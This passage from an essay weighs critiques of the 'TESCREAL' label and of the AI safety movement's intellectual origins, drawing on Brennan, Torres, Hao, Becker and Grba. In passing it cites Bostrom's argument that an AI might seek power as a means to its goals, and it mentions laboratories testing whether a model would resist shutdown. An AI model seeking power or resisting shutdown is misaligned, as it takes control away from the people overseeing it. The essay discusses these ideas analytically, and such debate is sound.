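In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan accepts much of the ancestry but rejects the conclusion that everyone who accepts one of the seven ideas accepts the rest, since plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan does agree that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share premises that would surprise most people, such as that human minds aren't special and that intelligence descended from ours should spread across the stars, and that an outsider needs a word for what they have in common. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

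Brennan also thinks Torres confuses thought experiments with plans. Philosophers ask whether it could be right to harm living people for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and many who find no flaw in the argument for doing so still refuse to act on it. They call this refusal "getting off the crazy train". Brennan concedes that nobody can give a principled reason for refusing at one point rather than another, which is roughly what worries Torres.

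Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years will work on AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about the climate, so "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This is right if the risk is high. If the risk is one in 10,000, the expected deaths among people now alive would be about 800,000, not much more than malaria causes in a single year. Then whether to put AI first depends heavily on how much future people count, which is a philosophical question.

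Two books published in 2025 gave general readers a version of the critics' case. In *Empire of AI*, the reporter Karen Hao describes an OpenAI divided between "boomers", who wanted to hurry, and "doomers", who feared extinction. She shows that these beliefs mattered inside the company, but gives at least as much weight to money and the pursuit of power. In *More Everything Forever*, the astrophysicist Adam Becker spends much of his time examining whether the imagined futures could happen, such as people living on Mars. This bears more directly on whether the transhumanists were right than tracing who belonged to which mailing list does.

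*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) also tries to answer the arguments. One objection is that writers such as Russell and Tegmark discuss "human interests" as if people's interests didn't conflict. This is a real gap in much of the alignment literature. Another objection is that software with a fixed goal would have no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom argues only that an AI might seek power as a means to whatever goal it already had.

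### Origins, members and growth

Critics who reject AI safety because eugenicists are among its intellectual ancestors commit the genetic fallacy of judging a claim by its origin. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also introduced correlation and regression. Researchers who measure racial bias in AI systems rightly use his statistics every day.

Origins do matter when we take a claim on trust. Suppose the Extropians would have expected superintelligence whether or not it was possible, because they longed for something like heaven. Then their expectation is no evidence either way, and we have to look at the machines. Origins can also suggest where to look for mistakes. People who grew up admiring intelligence may overrate what it can do, and a reader who knows this will check their claims about its power with extra care.

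Torres was already writing a series of articles on longtermism and eugenics before coming across Bostrom's 1996 email, according to Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. Someone who searches more than 100,000 messages for offensive ones will probably find some. Showing what the movement believed would require knowing how many messages were like Bostrom's and how other members answered them.

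A related error is to assume that people in the same circle accept all of its ideas. If 80% of a circle accepted each of the seven TESCREAL ideas, and people judged each idea independently, only 21% would accept all seven. The real share would be higher because the ideas go together, but many people could still reject some of them. The journalist R. U. Sirius, who has been close to transhumanism for decades, raised this issue with Torres in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* and planned to poll transhumanist veterans about it. Globaia's summary of the First Monday paper includes the caveat that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of the views, but people tend to lose sight of this once they start using "TESCREAList" as a noun.

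Torres's case shows that the label is a poor guide to which policies someone supports. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky supports nearly the same policy, a moratorium lasting at least a very long time, although the two hold opposite views of what the future is for.

Most people now in AI safety never read the Extropians list, but they can still work on questions that its members chose. The field's defenders are therefore also wrong to answer that it has outgrown its transhumanist origins. Growth is evidence of a break only if the newcomers brought different questions or started giving different answers. Sometimes they did, as with distributional shift. But when a laboratory tests whether its model would resist being shut down, it is investigating a possibility that Bostrom and Yudkowsky took seriously long before most machine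 learning researchers did.
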